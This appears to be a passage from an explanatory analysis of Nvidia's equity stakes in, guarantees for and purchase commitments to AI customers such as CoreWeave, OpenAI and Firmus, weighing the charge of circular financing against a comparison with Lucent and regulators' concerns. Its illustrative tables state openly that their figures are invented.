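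|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.60 |
| $1 | $4 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.20 |
| $4 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $3.00 |
| $9 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $6.00 |

In 2026, CoreWeave raised roughly nine dollars from lenders and bond investors for each dollar from new shares, which is close to the last row of the table. By this calculation, Nvidia invested $2 billion in shares, which it still owns, and sold $12 billion of equipment.

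That is an upper limit, because it counts borrowing that would mostly have happened without Nvidia's investment. The lenders behind CoreWeave's $8.5 billion financing in March relied on Meta's promise to pay. CoreWeave could probably have found another buyer for the shares, since Jane Street bought about $1 billion of its stock in April at a higher price. If only a tenth of the $18 billion of borrowing in the last row depended on Nvidia's investment, the extra sales would be about $2.3 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion Nvidia invested.

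Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Even $12 billion would be less than 3 percent of a year's data center sales at that pace, so the CoreWeave investment cannot explain much of the growth.

An investment can also work as a hidden discount. If a supplier pays a customer $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion, it has in effect taken $500 million off the price of its products while still recording the full price as revenue. Nvidia paid about 6 percent less than the market price for its CoreWeave shares, so there is no sign of a hidden discount to CoreWeave. Investors may have bid up the market price because they expected Nvidia to keep supporting CoreWeave, but that would have benefited CoreWeave's shareholders more than it distorted Nvidia's sales.

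The charge of circular financing is stronger against Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. In February 2026, Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). That was 27 percent of the round, and OpenAI spends heavily on computing, much of it done on Nvidia's chips.

### Whether the support hides weak demand

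CoreWeave's GPU rental prices rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, even for its older GPUs. They should have been falling if Nvidia's money were keeping unwanted data centers open. When a supplier helps a neocloud buy GPUs, it adds to the number for rent, which on its own would push prices down.

Nvidia's payments to CoreWeave support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the prices do. They made up only about 3 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but some of the machines reserved for Nvidia may not have been running yet.

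CoreWeave also had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September. Among its customers, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses and do not depend on Nvidia's investments, but some of the money that OpenAI pays CoreWeave may have originally come from Nvidia. OpenAI's three orders from CoreWeave in 2025 came to about $22.4 billion, equal to 17 percent of the September total, although CoreWeave has already delivered part of that computing and may have signed further orders since.

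The high GPU rental prices in 2026 are good evidence of current demand, but weaker evidence that the same companies could afford the GPUs if investors stopped covering AI companies' losses. AI companies bid up rents just as much when they spend investors' money as when they spend customers' money.

Even the largest buyers are running short of their own cash. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, projects that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026. That would be more than the cash from their operations for the first time. These companies can borrow easily, but demand for computing now depends partly on lenders' confidence, even where Nvidia provides no support.

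Firmus, an Australian neocloud, fits the critics' account better than CoreWeave does. In June 2026 Nvidia agreed to back Firmus' purchase of an estimated $15 billion of server racks with at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. Firmus had hoped to raise $5 billion in a public offering that valued it at $30 billion, but public investors declined to put up the money. It withdrew the offering in early October and began looking for at least $2 billion privately. Later that month, Parekh wrote, Nvidia, which had taken part in Firmus' last three funding rounds, was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

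Still, investors can refuse to buy a company's shares because the price is too high or its debts are too large, even when its customers are eager. The Firmus case shows that Nvidia's support can replace investors who decline to buy, but it would be evidence of weak customer demand only if Firmus' GPUs then sat idle.

### How far the practice has spread

CoreWeave is a small part of Nvidia's investments in other companies. Dina, drawing on Nvidia's quarterly filing, reported that these investments were worth $99 billion on 26 July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and $2.2 billion the year before that. About $48 billion was in publicly traded securities and another $48 billion was in private companies and similar holdings that Nvidia could not sell quickly. Nvidia had promised to invest a further $25 billion.

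Dina's article describes the portfolio as shares in "the companies that buy its chips", which overstates the circularity. The largest public holding at the end of June was $30 billion of shares in Intel, which mainly supplies rival and complementary chips. Nvidia had paid $5 billion for those shares, so a quarter of the portfolio's value was profit on Intel. Its stake in SpaceX, whose AI business does buy Nvidia's chips, was worth $21 billion, and its stake in CoreWeave was worth between $2 billion and $5 billion.

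Nvidia's investments in AI developers are closer to the circular financing that critics describe. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in the developers of the most advanced models. In March, Nvidia also invested $2 billion in Nebius, another neocloud, the same amount it had invested in CoreWeave. Kress called the arrangement a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning once set in motion. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called it overreaching.

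Nvidia has a commercial reason to finance customers such as CoreWeave beyond the next quarter's sales, because its largest customers are designing their own chips. In the quarter that ended in July, 45 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, about $40 billion, came from customers other than the very large cloud companies. Most of these customers were neoclouds and large enterprises, and their purchases had more than doubled in a year. Nvidia does not finance all of them, so $40 billion is a generous upper limit on the quarterly sales its support could affect.

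Nvidia's guarantees and promises to buy have grown even faster than its shareholdings. In October 2026 The Information counted up to $164.5 billion of these commitments supporting new data centers, and more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest directly in AI cloud companies. It reported the total in its headline as "more than $170 billion."

Several different totals are in circulation, and they overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together.

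| Nvidia's exposure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and similar investments | $99 billion | 26 July 2026 |
| Promised further investments | $25 billion | July quarter |
| Guarantees written for other companies | $3.5 billion | July quarter |
| Guarantee for a campus in Ohio | up to $105 billion | 17 August 2026 |
| Guarantees and other commitments to data centers, as counted by The Information | up to $164.5 billion | July quarter's disclosures |
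| All commitments to suppliers and customers | $540 billion | October quarter |

The $3.5 billion figure comes from *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of seven companies' filings, and the $540 billion figure comes from Shilov. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee after its July quarter ended but before it published the results. If The Information's count includes that guarantee, as its size suggests, Ohio alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. Other guarantees add $3.5 billion, and the remaining $56 billion or so would be mostly promises to buy or lease capacity. One of these promises is the $6.3 billion agreement with CoreWeave, which is a little under 4 percent of the total.

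Most of the $540 billion has little to do with financing customers. Cape Fear Advisors found that Nvidia's accounts for the July quarter included $279 billion of commitments to buy supplies and capacity. A chip company has to order memory and manufacturing long in advance, so these commitments would exist even if Nvidia had never invested in a customer. They would still become a problem in a downturn.

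### Why a maximum is not an expected loss

A guarantor reports the most it could have to pay. Estimating what it is likely to pay also requires knowing how probable a default is, when it might happen, and how much the guarantor could recover.

Suppose a guarantor backs a 20-year lease with rent of $5 billion a year. Its maximum exposure on the first day is $100 billion. All the figures in this example are invented.

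| What happens | What the guarantor pays |
|---|---|
| The tenant pays for all 20 years | nothing |
| The tenant defaults after 15 years, and nobody replaces it | $25 billion |
| The tenant defaults after 5 years, and a new tenant pays 60% of the old rent | $30 billion |
| The tenant defaults after 5 years, and nobody replaces it | $75 billion |
| The tenant never pays, and nobody replaces it | $100 billion |

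If the third outcome has a 10 percent chance and the tenant pays in every other case, the expected loss is $3 billion, or 3 percent of the maximum. The payments are also spread over 15 years, so their value today is even lower.

The expected loss of $3 billion can also mislead, because the guarantor in this example pays either nothing or $30 billion. An insurer can rely on the average because it has thousands of policies and only a few claims in any one year. Nvidia cannot rely on it in the same way, since it has a handful of very large commitments to companies in the same business.

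Cape Fear Advisors applied this reasoning to the Fed's estimate that seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, had more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Most of the total was leases and purchase orders for the companies' own use. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4 percent. Nvidia's $3.5 billion was one of the smallest amounts, well below Alphabet's $51.4 billion, Broadcom's $29 billion and Meta's $28 billion. The Ohio guarantee would raise total guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent, and make Nvidia's the largest.

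Nvidia had to file its accounts for the October quarter by 4 December. It had not filed them when Cape Fear Advisors checked on 30 November, so the detailed figures for guarantees date from the summer.

### The Ohio guarantee

The campus, called PORTS-Pike, belongs to SB Energy, a data center developer in which Nvidia also owns shares. OpenAI will be the tenant. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI became insolvent or missed payments and did not make them up. Because the commitment depends on the tenant's default, it works more like a lease guarantee than the loan guarantee described in Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

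In return, Nvidia said, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the campus. This is the clearest example of circular financing among Nvidia's deals. Nvidia could reasonably expect its investment in CoreWeave to lead to chip sales, but in Ohio it made exclusive use of its equipment part of the deal. It also owns shares in both the landlord and the tenant there.

Nvidia takes on the $105 billion guarantee in stages as the leases begin, rather than all at once in August, and the guarantee declines over 20 years. In November Kress added that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. Nvidia should therefore owe little or nothing if the campus is never built. It is still exposed if a tenant moves into a finished campus and later runs out of money, which is the larger danger with a lease of this length.

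In January 2026, Nvidia and CoreWeave said they would use Nvidia's "financial strength" to obtain sites. The Ohio deal also gives some idea of what they could have meant, though Nvidia has announced nothing comparable for CoreWeave.

### What a fall in demand would do to Nvidia

A chip company loses sales when its customers stop buying. If it also owns shares in those customers and guarantees their rent, the same drop in demand causes losses on the shares and the guarantees.

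The process could begin when an AI developer's revenue disappoints and it rents less computing. Rental prices then fall, and neoclouds earn less from the GPUs they already own. They cancel or postpone orders for new ones, so Nvidia's sales fall. Their shares also fall, which reduces the value of Nvidia's portfolio. If some neoclouds cannot pay their landlords or fill their data centers, Nvidia has to pay under its guarantees and capacity agreements. It then controls computing capacity that it must either rent out in a falling market or leave idle, and both make new chips harder to sell.

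The next table puts rough sizes on these losses. The starting amounts are real and the falls are invented.

| | Starting amount | Invented fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales outside the largest cloud companies | $40 billion a quarter | halved for a year, with 70% of the lost revenue being profit | $56 billion |
| Shareholdings | $99 billion | 40% | about $40 billion |
| Guarantees and other commitments | up to $164.5 billion | a tenth has to be paid and is not recovered | about $16 billion |

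The $112 billion total equals about five months of Nvidia's profit at its recent pace, since Technopolis News put Nvidia's net income for the October quarter at $64.9 billion. Nvidia could survive that loss, and half of it would come from chip sales that Nvidia would lose even if it had never financed anyone. The largest cloud companies would probably cut their orders too, which would make lost sales an even larger share of the loss.

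The guarantees look modest here because of the assumption that only a tenth of the maximum is paid. If OpenAI defaulted early in the Ohio lease and no other tenant wanted the campus, that one guarantee could cost more than the whole hypothetical loss on Nvidia's shares.

Kress told analysts in August that "Risk is limited". According to Parekh, she reasoned that if one customer failed, Nvidia could move its chips to others, and that its commitments would not all fall due at once even if several major customers defaulted.

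Moving the chips would work well if a single neocloud failed, because with rents rising, other companies would quickly take over its GPUs. It would work much less well in a general slump, when the companies that might take the chips would already have spare ones.

Her point about timing is stronger. A guarantor of rent usually has to pay as the rent falls due, and a 20-year lease spreads the cost over many years, during which the market might recover. Nvidia would therefore have time that a bank facing a run does not. But its shares would fall as soon as investors expected it to make the payments.

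The sell-off in October 2026 was a partial test. CoreWeave, Nebius and another neocloud, IREN, lost 15 to 20 percent of their stock market value within a week, which shows how closely Nvidia's holdings move together. But the other losses did not follow. CoreWeave's backlog had grown, rents were higher than in the spring, and Nvidia raised its sales forecast the next month. Investors had become less confident about debt while demand for computing was strong, so the sell-off gives little indication of what would happen if demand fell.

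### The comparison with telecom suppliers

Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that made telephone and internet equipment in the late 1990s. New phone companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them, and their suppliers lent them the money. Lucent, the largest American supplier, had about $8 billion of loans, loan commitments and guarantees to customers in September 2000. It had agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Many similar companies failed at about the same time, and Lucent's annual revenue fell by more than half in two years.

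| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers, excluding shares | about $8 billion | up to $164.5 billion |
| As a percentage of annual revenue | about 24% | about 36% |
| Compared with annual profit | more than six years' profit | less than eight months' profit |

Nvidia's annual figures are its October-quarter figures multiplied by four. Its commitments are larger relative to revenue than Lucent's were, although without the Ohio guarantee they would be only about 13 percent of revenue. They are far smaller relative to profit, and Nvidia earns enough to pay even a very large claim, whereas Lucent could not afford to lose the money it was lending. But using profits from the top of a boom makes Nvidia look safer than it is, because the slump that led to the claims would also reduce its profits.

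Nvidia's support also takes a different form. When a supplier lends its customer the price of the equipment, it records a sale before it has received any outside money. Nvidia's guarantees mostly help others lend. Its customers or their server makers pay cash for the chips, and Nvidia pays later only if a guarantee is called. Its revenue is therefore more secure than revenue from a supplier's own loans, even when the guarantee made the sale possible.

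GPUs were also in heavier use in 2026 than optical fiber was after the telecom boom, when much of the newly laid fiber carried no traffic for years. Even old GPUs were renting for more than they had a few months before. But unused fiber can still be used when demand catches up, while a GPU loses value every time a better one appears. If AI companies overbuild, investors are likely to be left with less usable equipment than telecom investors were.

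The customers in the two periods also differed. Many of the phone companies that suppliers financed had almost no profits, while the biggest buyers of AI chips are among the most profitable companies in the world. The Fed noted that these buyers' cash had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. The St. Louis Fed examined ten large technology companies and found that chipmakers were paying for their expansion out of their own funds while data center builders were relying more on debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). CoreWeave's interest costs are more than twice its operating income, so it resembles the phone companies much more than Microsoft or Meta does.

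Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI boom will require investment averaging about 3.6 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the telecom, railroad or electrification booms required. That estimate assumes developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, which they may not. The Fed was more cautious and expected the pace of AI investment to soon overtake that of the 1990s telecom boom.

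On this evidence, Nvidia is unlikely to end up like Lucent. The comparison better fits the neoclouds and developers with weak credit that have borrowed to build for a few large tenants.

### What regulators worry about

The Fed is mainly concerned with who would bear the losses. Large technology companies use guarantees and long leases to support weaker borrowers "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the large companies (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and others connected with the boom.

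Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech on 16 November that sell-offs can worsen when it is "hard to know where risk resides". A week earlier, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had made a similar point about complex AI financing, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). CoreWeave's October sell-off fits Barr's description fairly well. Investors could see the company's bond yields but not how much Nvidia would help, because the two companies had never specified it.

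Market professionals had also become more worried about AI. In a Fed survey of 23 of them in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. The sample is small, and the increase cannot be attributed to circular financing alone because respondents' worries about AI also included high share prices and cyberattacks.

None of these officials accused Nvidia of misreporting its revenue. They were asking how losses would spread, and the maximum figures are useful for that as long as nobody treats them as forecasts. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that the new structures let the industry raise more money, but add debt to individual projects and make it harder to see who has promised to pay.

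Nvidia had begun to adjust its terms before the Fed published its report. By October it was offering neoclouds credit support for shorter periods, in exchange for a smaller share of their revenue. Shorter commitments limit Nvidia's potential losses if a customer fails years later, but they give less protection to a landlord with a 15-year lease.

Jensen Huang, who built up Nvidia's policy of financing its customers, has resigned and no longer decides how far it goes. Kerravala reported that the board does not intend to bring him back. In her first week as interim chief executive, Kress described the conditions on the Ohio guarantee more precisely than Nvidia had before, but she announced no limit on new guarantees. A permanent successor could keep the policy, or could decide that Nvidia no longer needs to finance customers because they are competing for every chip.
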